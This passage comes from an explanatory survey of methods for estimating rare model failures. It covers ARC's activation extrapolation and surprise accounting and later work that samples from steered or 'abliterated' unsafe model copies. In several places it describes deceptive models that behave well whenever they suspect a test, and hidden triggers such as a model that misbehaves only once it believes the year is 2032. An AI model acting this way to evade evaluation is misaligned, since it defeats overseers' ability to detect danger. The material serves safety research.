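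The estimate is the weighted share of recorded prompts that produce the target, where each prompt has weight exp(−M(x)/T). The weights offset the walk's bias toward high logits. With T = 1, a prompt whose logit is 5 higher gets about 1/150 of the weight. Wu and Hilton adapted the proposal step from Greedy Coordinate Gradient, an algorithm for finding prompts that jailbreak a chatbot.

### Activation extrapolation

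Activation extrapolation runs the model on random prompts, fits a distribution to the activations or logits, and calculates how often the target would have the highest logit under that distribution. It can therefore estimate the target's probability even if none of the prompts produced the target.

The simpler version, Gaussian Logit Difference, subtracts the highest logit from the target's logit on each prompt. The difference is zero when the target has the highest logit and negative otherwise. If the difference has mean −5 and standard deviation 1, a Gaussian with those parameters reaches zero with probability 3 × 10⁻⁷. In practice, Wu and Hilton used a similar formula with four constants, fitted across all the target tokens for a distribution. They intended the method only as a simple baseline, since the difference can never be positive and so cannot be Gaussian.

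Quadratic Logit Decomposition is closer to ARC's other work. It uses the model's final activation vector, from which a single matrix multiplication gives all the logits:

1. Run the model on n random prompts and record the final activation vectors.
2. Shift and rescale the vectors so that their coordinates have mean 0 and variance 1 and are uncorrelated.
3. Find the shortest vector for which the target has the highest logit. If the activations were Gaussian, this would be the likeliest activation that produces the target.
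4. Split each recorded vector into a part *a* along that direction and a remainder *b*.
5. Combine every *a* with every *b*. The estimate is the share of these n² combinations in which the target has the highest logit.

Suppose the target needs an unusually large *a* and a suitable *b*, each of which occurs on one prompt in 1,000. A sample of 10,000 prompts contains about ten of each and probably none with both. But pairing every *a* with every *b* gives 100 million combinations, about 100 of which have both, so the estimate is one in a million. The full budget gives about 4.3 billion combinations, enough to register a probability of 10⁻⁹. The computer can count the successful combinations without checking each one, because for any given *b*, the values of *a* that make the target win form a single interval. It can sort the *a* values once and look up how many fall inside each interval.

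This method applies the presumption of independence to a trained model. The two parts are uncorrelated by construction, but they can still be dependent. If large values of *a* tend to occur on the same prompts as suitable values of *b*, the estimate is too low. The method works best when the two parts contribute about equally. If reaching the target required a value of *a* that occurs once in a million prompts, the sample would probably contain no such value, and recombining would not help.

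Hilton explained that the method grew out of an attempt to model the logits as Gaussian. The tails of the real distribution, which determine the rare outputs, did not match a Gaussian fitted to the bulk. Most of the benefit came from splitting the activations into two parts. Wu reports that treating one of the parts as Gaussian made the estimates worse, even though it can give a nonzero estimate where plain recombination gives zero. Splitting the activations into three parts would give n³ combinations, but the sorting shortcut would no longer work.

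Wu calls activation extrapolation a hybrid of sampling and a deduction–projection estimator, because it runs samples through nearly the whole network and uses deduction only for the last step. He and Hilton also tried more mechanistic estimators based on covariance propagation, which work layer by layer. These did poorly because the activations were highly non-Gaussian, especially when the prompts used only a small set of tokens. Covariance propagation works much better on wide random MLPs, whose activations are close enough to Gaussian for the approximation to work.

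### Results

Averaged over the eight distributions, the ranking was clear:

1. the two importance sampling methods
2. Quadratic Logit Decomposition
3. Gaussian Logit Difference
4. the best constant guess, standing in for naive sampling

Gaussian Logit Difference was barely better than the constant guess.

Among the importance sampling methods, the independent-token method did best on smaller models and Metropolis–Hastings did best on larger ones. Wu and Hilton believe this is because larger models are harder to approximate as linear functions and their outputs depend more on combinations of tokens.

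The results also varied widely between input distributions. Metropolis–Hastings did better on the hexadecimal strings and the "A for American" lists, while the independent-token method was far better on Spanish text. An audience member asked Hilton about the large variation in Quadratic Logit Decomposition's loss, and Hilton suggested that some distributions may be much harder than others.

Hilton said in the talk that black-box methods are "in the lead", although the white-box method gave a significant benefit over naive sampling. But Wu says in his thesis that the baselines were quite weak and beating them was not particularly impressive. In the rare-event test on random networks, by contrast, cumulant propagation also beat methods that extrapolate from samples.

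Importance sampling's lead might have been larger with more effort. The Alignment Research Center's *Low Probability Estimation in Language Models*, a summary of the paper, says that more advanced samplers such as twisted sequential Monte Carlo may have done better. The researchers did not implement them because they were more interested in activation extrapolation. On the other hand, Quadratic Logit Decomposition analyzes only the last layer, so it does not test what a full analysis of the weights could achieve.

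### Why importance sampling is not mechanistic

Importance sampling uses gradients, which depend on the weights, and Hilton acknowledged that the line between white-box and black-box methods is a little arbitrary. Importance sampling is non-mechanistic because it has to find prompts that produce the target and relies on the assumption that they represent the ones it has not found. In the example with punctuation marks, that assumption halved the estimate. If the search finds no such prompt, the estimate is zero. Importance sampling is therefore at least as hard as the search in adversarial training.

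Estimating the probability of an output can be easy even when finding an input that produces it is not. Wu and Hilton give the example of a model that outputs the SHA-256 hash of its input, a string of 256 bits that looks random. Finding an input with a given hash is computationally infeasible, but if we treat the bits as independent coin flips, the probability of any particular hash is 2⁻²⁵⁶. In their conference slides, they call activation extrapolation "non-constructive", in contrast to methods that need explicit examples.

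The Alignment Research Center's *Estimating Tail Risk in Neural Networks* (2024) gives a variant of the earlier example of a catastrophe detector with three independent conditions. In this variant, the detector responds only when 20 of the model's features are active at once. Each feature is active on 1% of inputs, so the estimated probability of a response is 10⁻⁴⁰. A search would be unlikely to find such an input by chance, but the estimate shows that the model has the parts needed to produce a catastrophe.

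Estimates of this kind could be useful even if they were far from exact, because they only have to distinguish a deceptive model from a benign one. A deceptive model that behaves well whenever it suspects a test will occasionally mistake a test for real use, so it has a tiny probability of behaving catastrophically during testing. That probability is still much higher than a benign model's, because catastrophic actions are too complex to occur by accident. This argument depends on a detector that recognises catastrophes reliably and has few false alarms, which the Alignment Research Center does not yet know how to build.

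### Training a model to lower the estimate

The mechanistic training described earlier adjusts a model's weights to lower an estimate. One could do the same with the estimated probability of bad behaviour, and Wu and Hilton argue that this generalises adversarial training.

With importance sampling, only prompts on which the model misbehaves contribute to the estimate. Reducing the estimate therefore means finding such prompts and training the model to behave differently on them, which is essentially adversarial training. Conversely, any method of searching for bad prompts can become an importance sampling method if one can calculate how much more likely it makes each prompt, as Wu and Hilton showed by adapting Greedy Coordinate Gradient.

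Activation extrapolation does not correspond to any search for prompts, so training a model to reduce its estimate would be a new kind of training. With Quadratic Logit Decomposition, for example, the estimate can be above zero because *a* from one prompt and *b* from another would together produce the bad output. Training could make that combination less likely before anyone had found a prompt that contains it. This is the main reason Wu and Hilton remained interested in the approach even though it came second.

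The Alignment Research Center had sketched a version of this that uses covariance propagation. The testers would look for a Gaussian distribution of inputs with the highest estimated probability of catastrophe, rather than for individual bad inputs. They would then train the model to lower that probability, which would guard against a range of inputs at once. A related technique, latent adversarial training, searches for small changes to a model's activations that cause bad behaviour, so it also doesn't need an input that causes it.

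Training could reduce the estimate without reducing the true probability. For example, the Quadratic Logit Decomposition estimate could fall if the dangerous values of *a* and *b* became rarer overall but occurred together more often. Wu and Hilton did not train a model on any of their estimates, so their paper argues for the proposal but doesn't test it.

### Single tokens, independent prompts and tiny models

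The experiment was far simpler than the problem that motivates it. A developer could block a single dangerous output token with a filter, but the behaviours that worry ARC probably involve long outputs or actions in the outside world, such as carrying out a plan. Hilton agreed with a questioner that a practical method would have to follow a model through many steps, perhaps including calls to other programs, and said that this sounds "scarily ambitious".

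David Matolcsi, a former ARC researcher, doubts that it can be done. In *David Matolcsi's Shortform*, he recalls friends asking whether ARC meant to estimate the probability that ChatGPT says a particular word after 100 words of reasoning, which they thought was clearly impossible. He answered that the estimate only has to be as good as the model's own knowledge, but he could not explain what that meant. A reply in the same thread calls Wu and Hilton's paper a negative, though not conclusive, result for ARC's agenda because the method inspired by ARC's ideas did worse than the baseline.

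Sampling tokens independently is another simplification. The independent-token method requires it, and it makes the Metropolis–Hastings walk much easier. The two extrapolation methods would work unchanged on more realistic prompts, such as text from another language model, but Wu and Hilton did not test this.

The behaviour must be formally defined, but the definition can rely on another model's judgement. For example, one can define "the model writes buggy code" by passing the model's output to GPT-4, asking whether the code contains bugs, and checking whether the answer ends in "YES". This definition is precise, but it is only as good as GPT-4's judgement, and any estimator that works from the weights would also have to analyse GPT-4.

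The models were also tiny, with at most four layers, while Wu notes that modern transformers can have over a hundred. Researchers have since used other methods to estimate rare failures in larger models, including in *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (Angell, Singhal and colleagues, 2026) and the post *Predicting rare LLM failures with 30 fewer rollouts*.

Hilton said ARC still had theoretical reasons to expect white-box methods to win eventually, but had not shown this in realistic transformers, where an algorithm has to find and exploit all the structure that training created. ARC therefore moved in the opposite direction, back to models even simpler than a one-layer transformer, beginning with random half-spaces and random MLPs.

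## Rare failures of larger language models

While ARC went back to simpler networks, other researchers applied rare-event estimation to larger language models. All their methods run the model, so none is mechanistic. Most also estimate a different probability from Wu and Hilton, who drew prompts at random and always took the highest-scoring token. The later work usually fixes the prompt and samples the model's tokens at random, as chatbots do, to estimate how often the same request leads to a harmful answer.

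A single answer per request reveals little about rare failures. Angell and colleagues gave five models 313 harmful requests from StrongREJECT, a safety benchmark. When Llama-3.1-8B always chose its most likely next token, it answered 1.6% of the requests harmfully. When it answered each request 10,000 times with random sampling, it gave at least one harmful answer to 74% of them. For Olmo-3-7B, the safest of the five, the share rose from 0.3% to 17.9%.

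### Sampling from a less safe version of the model

Angell and colleagues estimate these probabilities with fewer runs by using importance sampling on the answers instead of the prompts. They build an unsafe version of the model by activation steering, which adds a fixed vector to the model's activations. The vector is the difference between the average activations on unsafe and safe examples. Harmful answers are common in the unsafe version, so they correct the estimate by weighting each one by its probability under the original model divided by its probability under the unsafe version.

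This ratio is a product over all the tokens in the answer, so small differences build up. If the unsafe version makes each of 100 tokens 5% more likely, the answer counts as only about 1/130 of an answer. To keep the ratios from varying too much, Angell and colleagues mix some of the original model's token probabilities into the unsafe version's, and can switch to the original model after the first few tokens. They tune these settings on a tenth of the requests.

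The method needed 10 to 20 times fewer samples than plain sampling. About 500 were enough to estimate a probability near 10⁻⁴. However, Angell and colleagues estimated the true values from 10,000 plain samples and left out requests for which those samples contained no harmful answer, so the comparison can't confirm estimates much below 10⁻⁴. Some of their estimates are far lower, such as 5 × 10⁻¹² for one request to the model Phi-4. A harmless-looking rewording of that request raises the estimate to 1.5 × 10⁻³.

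In *Rare Event Estimation via Iterative Unalignment*, Yang, Mittal and colleagues (2026) change the model's weights instead of its activations. They train the model towards a signal that tends to accompany the event, so they need no examples of the event itself, and they add a penalty for drifting too far from the original model. They tested the method on more than 300 events in GPT-2 Small and a 2.6-billion-parameter version of Gemma-2, with independent reference values for probabilities as low as 10⁻⁹. In the most easily verified setting, the method was on average over 800 times as efficient as plain sampling for events rarer than 10⁻⁷, even after accounting for training. They acknowledge that the sampled answers can look perfectly consistent even when the altered model misses other routes to the same event.

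### Searching for rare answers step by step

Dorman, Gillman and colleagues (2026), in *Rare Event Analysis of Large Language Models*, borrow their method from statistical physics. They estimate how a numerical score, such as reading difficulty, is distributed over a model's answers to one prompt:

1. Start from an answer, cut it at a random point and let the model rewrite the rest.
2. Accept or reject the new version by the Metropolis–Hastings rule, with each answer x meant to appear in proportion to p(x)·exp(−λφ(x)). Here p(x) is its normal probability, φ(x) is its score and λ sets the strength and direction of the bias.
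3. After 40,000 steps, strengthen the bias and continue, for ten values of λ in each direction.
4. Pool the answers from all the biases, add some ordinary samples, and reweight everything to recover the original distribution.

This method reached scores orders of magnitude rarer than plain sampling did with the same number of tokens, over 400 million. Dorman and colleagues also checked their errors more carefully than most. They discarded the first tenth of each random walk and any bias setting at which the walks had not converged, and computed 96% intervals by repeatedly resampling the walks. They also compared results from half the steps with those from all of them. Some estimates in the far tail changed by nearly their own size, so they trust only the order of magnitude there.

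The model, TinyStories-8M, has eight million parameters and writes children's stories, so this is not yet a test at practical size. Dorman and colleagues argue that the computation required is no obstacle, since they needed roughly one billion tokens, which Google's Gemini processes in a few seconds. A more serious obstacle is that the walk moves by rewriting existing answers, so it may never reach an unrelated kind of answer. When Yang and colleagues tried the method on events with verified probabilities below about 10⁻⁵, it found no instances.

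Liu, Didier and colleagues (2026), in *Weighted Ensemble Sampling for Rare-Event Estimation in Language Models*, generate many answers in parallel, pause at intervals, and group the unfinished answers by how likely each seems to end in the rare event. They then copy answers in groups that have few and drop some from groups that have many, adjusting the weights so that each group's total weight stays the same. The estimate is right on average however they form the groups, but grouping by a poor signal saves little or no computation.

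A related method needs only ordinary access to a chatbot. Eshra, Al-Lawati and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models*, estimated how often artificial 40-token prompts make a model run on for 20,000 tokens or more. For Claude Sonnet 4.6 at high reasoning effort, a tenth of the prompts gave answers above 878 tokens. They varied those prompts at random, keeping only variants that stayed above 878, and a tenth of the new set exceeded 1,719. The next threshold was 8,118, and 33.5% of the prompts in the last set reached 20,000. The estimate is therefore

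0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.335 = 0.000335

from 3,700 runs, in which plain sampling would expect to see about one such answer. The figure depends on the artificial prompts, though. For some models, generating them from a different model's vocabulary changed the estimate by up to two orders of magnitude.

### Extrapolating from a model that fails often

In the forum post *Predicting Rare LLM Failures with 30× Fewer Rollouts*, Pernice and Aranguri estimate how often Qwen 3 4B, a model with four billion parameters, complies with a given harmful request. They also use an "abliterated" copy, which lacks the direction in the activations that produces refusals and so complies far more often. At every token they run both models on the text so far and mix their logits:

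α × (logits of the original) + (1 − α) × (logits of the copy)

Pernice and Aranguri draw each token from the mixture, which ranges from the abliterated copy at α = 0 to the original at α = 1. They found that once the compliance rate is well below 100%, its logarithm falls roughly in a straight line as α rises.

A simple case suggests why. Suppose the outcome depends only on whether the answer begins with "Sure" or "Sorry". The log odds between two tokens are the difference between their logits, which changes linearly with α. For a rare event, the odds and the probability are almost equal, so the log probability is also nearly linear in α. Real answers involve many choices, so the straight line has been observed for them but not proved.

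With invented counts, the method runs as follows:

1. Start at α = 0.95 and go down in steps of 0.05, drawing ten answers at each, until at least half comply. Suppose this happens at α = 0.50, after 100 answers.
2. Go back up from there, drawing 100 answers at each α, until none complies. Suppose that 60, 32, 10, 3, 1 and 0 comply at α = 0.50, 0.55, 0.60, 0.65, 0.70 and 0.75. This takes 600 answers.
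3. Leave out the 60 and the 0. The base-10 logarithms of the other four rates are −0.49, −1.00, −1.52 and −2.00, and the best straight line through them falls by 0.504 per step.
4. Extend the line six more steps, to α = 1. It reaches −5.03, so the estimated compliance rate is about 9 in a million.

Plain sampling would need about a million answers to produce nine that comply, while this estimate used 700. But the estimate is sensitive to chance. If two answers had complied at α = 0.70 instead of one, it would have been about 50 in a million.

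The 30-fold saving in the title refers to identifying the requests that the model sometimes complies with, which is easier than estimating how often it complies. Pernice and Aranguri took harmful requests from HarmBench that the model never complied with in 100 answers. They measured how well each method could distinguish requests with at least one compliant answer in 100,000 from those with none. A method can do well on this test by ranking the requests correctly, even if its estimated rates are off. Their method also beat importance sampling, but only a basic version that sampled directly from the abliterated copy, without the tuning that Angell and colleagues use.

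### Forecasting from the riskiest queries

A developer also needs to know what will happen across the different queries that users send. In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) define a query's elicitation probability as the chance that a randomly sampled answer to it shows the unwanted behaviour. They use a small test to forecast the highest elicitation probability among the queries in a much larger deployment.

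They convert each probability p into a score, −ln(−ln p), and take the ten highest scores. They then fit a straight line relating each score to the logarithm of the share of queries that score at least as high, and extend the line to rarer queries. Extreme value theory, the statistics of maxima, partly justifies this. The largest values from many distributions follow one of three standard patterns, and one of these, the Gumbel, gives a straight line.

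Suppose that among 1,000 queries the tenth-highest elicitation probability is 10⁻⁶ and the highest is 10⁻⁴. Between the top 1% of queries and the top 0.1%, the exponent goes from −6 to −4, which divides it by 1.5. Extrapolating from just these two points, we divide the exponent by 1.5 again for each tenfold increase in queries. The highest probability to expect is then about 10⁻²·⁷, or 0.2%, among 10,000 queries and about 1.7% among 100,000.

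Jones and colleagues tested this kind of forecast on Claude models, using queries about 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances. When they used 900 queries to forecast behaviour over 90,000, the forecasts were within a factor of ten of the truth 86% of the time. Across all their settings, this fell to 72%, and the average error was 1.7 orders of magnitude, so some forecasts were far off. In most of these tests, the behaviour was producing one fixed harmful sentence, because calculating its probability takes little compute. In a smaller test that sampled whole answers from Claude 3.5 Haiku, the average error was a factor of about 1.5.

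Angell and colleagues applied the same kind of forecast to their own estimates, which count any harmful answer. They used 30% of a set of 7,725 reworded requests to predict how high the risk would go among the rest, and the prediction was close.

### Failures with a separate trigger

The main assumptions of these four approaches differ, but each concerns failures that the runs did not show.

| Work | Quantity estimated | Reported gain over plain sampling | What has to hold |
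|---|---|---|---|
| Angell and colleagues | Chance of a harmful answer to one request | 10 to 20 times fewer samples | The unsafe version fails in the same ways as the original |
| Dorman and colleagues | Distribution of a score over answers to one prompt | Much rarer scores for the same number of tokens | The random walk reaches every important kind of answer |
| Pernice and Aranguri | Rate of compliance with one request | Up to 30 times fewer answers, for ranking requests | The line stays straight all the way to the original model |
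| Jones and colleagues | Highest risk among many queries | Forecasts for up to 1,000 times as many queries | Later queries resemble the tested ones, and the trend continues |

A failure with its own trigger can make any of these assumptions false. Suppose that in the example with Qwen, one answer in 10,000 opens with an unusual phrase, after which the model always complies, and that removing the refusal direction does not make the phrase more likely. The true compliance rate is then about 109 in a million, twelve times the estimate. But there is only a 6% chance that any of the 600 answers used to fit the line contains the phrase, so the line would usually look the same. Importance sampling from the abliterated copy would usually miss the phrase too, as it missed the question marks in the earlier example.

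Jones and colleagues' forecasts have the same limitation. The model in the earlier example, which misbehaves only once it is convinced that the year is 2032, could have tiny elicitation probabilities on every tested query, and those probabilities would provide no information about how it would behave in 2032.

Mechanistic estimation is meant to catch such a case by using the model's weights to detect the trigger and predict what follows it. The Alignment Research Center argues that even a crude estimate could be enough, but nobody has an estimator that can provide one for a language model of practical size. For now, developers who want a numerical estimate have to use methods that can miss a separate trigger.

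One can reply that many practical risks have no separate trigger. When users reword a harmful request until it works, or a chatbot flatters people a little too much, the failures are more extreme versions of what ordinary tests already show. For risks like these, the regularity has mostly held when researchers checked it. In addition to the tests above, Eshra and colleagues found that their estimates agreed with plain sampling in all four cases they compared. *Measuring Five-Nines Reliability* (2026) reports that a small set of inputs causes a disproportionate share of errors on school maths problems. Sampling more heavily from such inputs gave standard errors of about 1% of the estimate for models that fail on between 1 in 10,000 and 1 in 1,000 problems.

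Developers already rely on a similar regularity for more common behaviours. OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026) describes a check that replays past conversations using a new model. *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* reports that in a study of GPT-5.4, when a behaviour's rate changed by at least a factor of 1.5, the check correctly predicted the direction of the change 92% of the time.

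This is a good reason to use these methods for misuse and everyday failures. It is much weaker evidence that they would work on a model that conceals something, because researchers can only score an estimate against a failure whose true rate is known. The tests therefore cover only failures that somebody has already found or thought to define, which excludes hidden triggers.

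## What has been achieved on trained networks

The evidence on trained networks is limited, and most of it comes from models with fewer than 10,000 parameters. The exception is networks with one hidden layer and Gaussian inputs, where covariance propagation is exact for any weights.

### High-order cumulants after training

High-order cumulants are small in a wide random network, but training can make a few of them large.

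Suppose four activations in a layer are independent, each equal to +1 or −1 with equal probability, and training has made a fifth equal to their product. Any four of the five are independent, so every joint cumulant of two, three or four different activations is zero. The joint cumulant of all five is 1. In a random network of width n = 256, a joint cumulant of five different neurons is typically at most about 1/n², or 1/65,000.

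Now let a neuron in the next layer compute

ReLU(s₁ + s₂ + s₃ + s₄ + s₅ − 4)

which is 1 when all five activations are +1 and 0 otherwise. Its true average is 1/16, because the fifth activation is always +1 when the other four are. But the joint cumulants up to order four are the same as for five independent activations, which would give an average of 1/32. An estimator that keeps only those cumulants has no way to tell the two cases apart.

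Raising the maximum order K to 5 would fix this example. But training could also link 20 activations, and keeping every cumulant up to order 20 would take about n²¹ operations per layer. ARC suspects that an estimator could handle such cases if it were given advice about which high-order cumulants to track.

### Two layers, with the second one trained

Neyman and colleagues studied one of the simplest networks in which this problem arises. It has a very wide hidden layer with random incoming weights w₁ to w_m, and a single output neuron whose incoming weights v₁ to v_m come from training. The output neuron receives

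f(x) = v₁φ(w₁·x) + … + v_mφ(w_m·x)

and applies an activation function to it. Without that last activation function, this would be the easy case with an exact answer. With it, the average output depends on the whole distribution of f. If the hidden layer is wide enough, training can make f approximate almost any function of the input, including one whose important cumulants are of high order. Neyman and colleagues therefore do not expect cumulant propagation to work here.

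They instead approximate f by a polynomial of high degree in the inputs and write it in the Hermite basis. The coefficients of degree 1 form a list, those of degree 2 form a matrix, and those of degree k form a table with k indices, called a tensor. All the cumulants of f can be calculated from these tensors. For example, take a polynomial with only a list b and a symmetric matrix S:

f(x) = Σ bᵢxᵢ + ½ Σ S(i, j)·(xᵢxⱼ minus its average)

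Its variance and third cumulant are

Var(f) = Σ bᵢ² + ½ Σ S(i, j)²

κ₃(f) = 3 Σ bᵢ·S(i, j)·bⱼ + Σ S(i, j)·S(j, k)·S(k, i)

Each term of the third cumulant joins three tensors by their shared indices. The first term has S connecting two copies of b. Three copies of S form a triangle in the second term. With a single input and b = S = 1, the variance is 1.5 and the third cumulant is 4. When f has tensors of every degree, there are infinitely many ways to join them.

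The two remaining tasks are to find the tensors and to add up the terms. Neyman and colleagues solve the first by supplying the tensors as advice. The advice is allowed to be about as long as the list of weights, so the tensors fit if the hidden layer is very wide. With 100 inputs, the tensor of degree 4 has 100 million entries, about as many as the weights in a network with a million hidden neurons. They also believe that an algorithm can learn the tensors alongside the network. This is plausible because f is a weighted sum with weights v₁ to v_m, so its coefficients change predictably when a training step changes those weights.

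The second task was unsolved when they reported on it in November 2025. If the hidden layer is enormous compared with the input, a single run of the network takes long enough for the estimator to approximate the sum by brute force. If the hidden layer is only large, the estimator would need a faster way to calculate the terms and a way to identify the negligible ones. Hilton and colleagues' later estimator for contractions of random tensors does not solve this problem, because the tensors here come from training.

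Neyman and colleagues published no measurements for this problem. They saw reasons a finished algorithm might be either slower or faster than sampling in practice. Even a full solution would cover only a narrow setting, since the first layer stays random.

### AlgZoo and its smallest model

ARC has also tried to understand very small trained models completely. In *AlgZoo*, Hilton (2026) released a collection of such models, with 8 to 1,408 parameters, as test cases for other researchers.

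The models ARC has studied longest are recurrent neural networks, which read a sequence one number at a time and apply the same weights at each step. Their task is to find the position of the second-largest number. A model with d hidden neurons starts with all of them at zero and updates them by

h_new = ReLU(W_hh · h_old + W_hi · x)

where x is the next number in the sequence. After the last number, a third matrix, W_oh, turns the hidden neurons into one logit for each position, and the model picks the position with the highest logit. For sequences of n numbers, the three matrices have d, d² and nd entries, so the model has

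d + d² + nd

parameters. The inputs are independent standard Gaussians, and the quantity to estimate is the model's accuracy.

| Hidden neurons | Sequence length | Parameters | Accuracy | ARC's estimate of the accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 2 | 10 | 99.99% | Far more efficient than sampling |
| 4 | 3 | 32 | 98.5% | Roughly as efficient as sampling |
| 16 | 10 | 432 | 95.3% | None that competes with sampling |

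With only two numbers, the second-largest is simply the smaller one. The Alignment Research Center gives a set of weights for which the 10-parameter network is always right. One hidden neuron has input weight +1 and the other −1. In W_hh, each neuron has weight −1 on itself and +1 on the other. Suppose the inputs are 3 and 5:

1. After the first number, the neurons hold ReLU(3) = 3 and ReLU(−3) = 0.
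2. After the second, they hold ReLU(−3 + 5) = 2 and ReLU(3 − 5) = 0.
3. The logit for the first position is the first neuron minus the second, and the logit for the second position is the reverse. They are 2 and −2, so the model correctly picks the first position.

For any two inputs, the logits are x₁ − x₀ and x₀ − x₁, where x₀ is the first number and x₁ the second.

The trained model works almost the same way, but its weights are slightly off. Its second logit minus its first is a₀x₀ − a₁x₁, where the positive coefficients a₀ and a₁ depend on which neurons are active. The plane of possible inputs divides into six wedge-shaped regions, each with its own coefficients. In four of them the model is always right. The other two contain the line where the inputs are equal, and there a₀ and a₁ differ by about one part in 2,048. The model should switch its answer on that line, but it switches on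 a line with a slightly different slope.

It is therefore wrong only on inputs between the two lines. The angle between them is about half of 1/2,048 radians, and it occurs once on each side of the origin. Gaussian inputs are equally likely to point in any direction, so the error rate is

(1/2,048) / 2π, or about 1 in 13,000

which is very close to the measured rate. This takes only a handful of operations, whereas sampling would need tens of thousands of runs to be as accurate.

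### Surprise accounting

An estimate can be accurate even when the explanation behind it is incomplete, so ARC uses a second measure called surprise accounting. It adds the surprise in the explanation itself to the surprise that remains given the explanation. An event with probability 2⁻ᵇ carries b bits of surprise.

Suppose a network answers 20 yes-or-no questions correctly. Random guessing would succeed once in 2²⁰ attempts, so the result carries 20 bits of surprise. A researcher then shows that all 20 answers follow if three particular weights are positive, and checks that they are. If each weight was equally likely to be positive or negative, their three signs carry three bits of surprise. Given those signs, the answers carry none, so the total falls from 20 bits to three.

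ARC says it fully understands a model when the total is no larger than the number of bits of optimization that went into selecting the model. Picking the best of eight random models, for instance, takes three bits. For the 10-parameter model, the account runs as follows:

- Rescaling the neurons so that the input weights are +1 and −1 gives an exactly equivalent model, so it carries no surprise.
- Checking the signs of all ten weights, and whether each of the four entries of W_hh is larger or smaller than 1 in size, carries 14 bits.
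- Checking which coefficient is larger in each of the four easy regions carries 4 bits.
- Checking that the coefficients agree to one part in 2¹¹ in the other two regions carries 22 bits.

The total is about 40 bits, and almost no surprise remains because the calculation is essentially exact. ARC considers it plausible that training used about that much optimization, since it probably had to make the coefficients in the last two regions nearly equal. But nobody has measured how much optimization training used, so the conclusion that the network is fully understood is partly a judgement.

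Surprise also lacks a settled definition. One could measure an explanation by its length, by how much information it adds about the activations, or by the computation needed to use it, and these measures can give different results. The total also depends on what the estimator does by default. If it tracks every covariance automatically, the covariances don't have to be included in the explanation and add nothing to its measured size.

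### From 32 parameters to 432

Checking every region one by one works for the smallest model, but the number of regions grows exponentially with depth, and a recurrent network is in effect deeper when it reads a longer sequence. For a much deeper model, the checks would add more bits of surprise than the weights could store, and they would take far longer than sampling.

ARC shortened the analysis of the 32-parameter model by using approximate symmetries among its weights. This produced two estimates that take different amounts of compute and roughly match sampling. Because a single estimate could be right by luck, ARC added random noise to the weights many times and averaged the squared error over the noisy models. ARC thinks it more or less fully understands this model, but is less sure of this than it is for the smaller one. The analysis also led to a hand-built model with 99.99% accuracy.

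For the 432-parameter model, ARC looked for neurons with recognisable functions. Neurons 2 and 4 form a nearly separate circuit that tracks the largest number so far. If m is their sum before the next number x arrives, they update approximately to

neuron 2 = m

neuron 4 = ReLU(x − m)

The pair's new sum is the larger of m and x. On the inputs 1, 3 and 2, the pair goes from (0, 0) to (0, 1), (1, 2) and (3, 0), so the sum is 1, then 3, then 3. If the first inputs are negative, the sum stays at zero until a positive number arrives.

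Neurons 1, 6 and 7 build on this circuit. Two of them each leave out one recent number, take the maximum of the rest and subtract the latest number. This is useful because when the number left out is the largest, the maximum of the rest is the second-largest. ARC extended the idea to all ten positions and built a model by hand with 22 hidden neurons and 99% accuracy.

This gives real insight into how the trained model works, but it falls well short of estimating the model's accuracy. Most of the other 11 neurons have denser connections, and ARC has not matched most of the trained model's neurons to those of the hand-built one. The descriptions of the five neurons are also approximate, and their errors matter more as the analysis moves to more complicated neurons.

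A thousand random sequences are enough to estimate this model's accuracy to within about 0.7 percentage points. The Alignment Research Center says it would be a major research breakthrough for a mechanistic estimate even to match sampling on this model, or on most of the larger ones in AlgZoo. It posed the 432-parameter model as an open challenge.

As of early December 2026, nobody appears to have published a method that meets it. Readers have described more of the neurons, in part by fitting formulas to activations observed while running the model. Such formulas can help show what to look for, but a mechanistic estimate requires deriving them from the weights. *Returning to ARC*, a 2026 post by the group's returning executive director, still gives a less than 50% chance that explaining a trained network's behaviour is not much harder than training it.

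### Estimating the accuracy of a small transformer

Two years before AlgZoo, *max of k Heuristic Estimator* (Wu, 2024) used a trained transformer's weights to estimate its soft accuracy, the average probability it assigns to the correct answer. The transformer has one layer and one attention head, which determines how much each token contributes. It receives ten different whole numbers from 1 to 64 and should output the largest.

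The method does not assume that anything is Gaussian. It describes each distribution by ten numbers: the average of its lowest tenth, the average of the next tenth, and so on. To add two independent quantities, it forms all 100 possible sums, sorts them, and averages them in groups of ten. The estimate then takes these steps:

1. Fix the value of the largest number and of the last number in the sequence. Calculate from the weights how the attention scores are distributed, both for the largest number and for the others.
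2. Turn the scores into attention weights, treating the scores of different tokens as independent, and average over the possible last numbers.
3. Estimate the distribution of each logit, treating the contributions to it as independent.
4. Turn the logits into the probability of the correct answer. Repeat for every possible largest number and take the weighted average.

The estimated accuracy was 0.99992 and the true accuracy was 0.99990. This is a weak test, since assuming that the model was perfect would have given an error of only 0.0001. Wu therefore added random noise to all the weights and tried the method on 100 noisy models. The estimates followed the true accuracies but were about 2.5 percentage points too high on average.

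Sampling would have given a more accurate estimate with the same compute. The probabilities lie between 0 and 1, so their variance is at most 0.25, and 400 random inputs are enough for a typical error of 2.5 percentage points. Running a model this small 400 times takes a tiny fraction of the three seconds the estimate took. The experiment does show that the presumption of independence can give a sensible answer on a trained network with attention, but Wu had to work out by hand how to organise the calculation for this architecture.

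### Proving a lower bound instead

Gross, Agrawal and colleagues (2024), in *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability*, studied almost the same kind of transformer. They trained 151 models, from different random starting points, to find the largest of four numbers from 0 to 63. They wanted certainty, so for each model they looked for a proof that its accuracy is at least some value, using as little computation as possible.

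The models use a simple algorithm. The attention head gives each number about 3.4 times as much weight as a number smaller by one, and then copies whatever it attends to. If the two largest numbers are 50 and 47, for example, 50 gets about 40 times as much weight as 47 (3.4³). The order of the numbers hardly matters.

With four numbers there are about 16.8 million possible sequences, so a computer can run the model on all of them. This is a proof too, but a very long one. Shorter proofs use knowledge of the algorithm to cover many sequences at once and assume the worst about everything that the knowledge leaves out. Gross and colleagues tried 102 strategies, including these three:

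| Proof | Guaranteed accuracy, on average | FLOPs |
|---|---|---|
| Run every sequence | 99.92% | 140 trillion |
| Treat attention, copying and the direct path from input to output separately | 95.3% | 34 million |
| Also use the simple pattern in the attention scores | 70.2% | 2 million |

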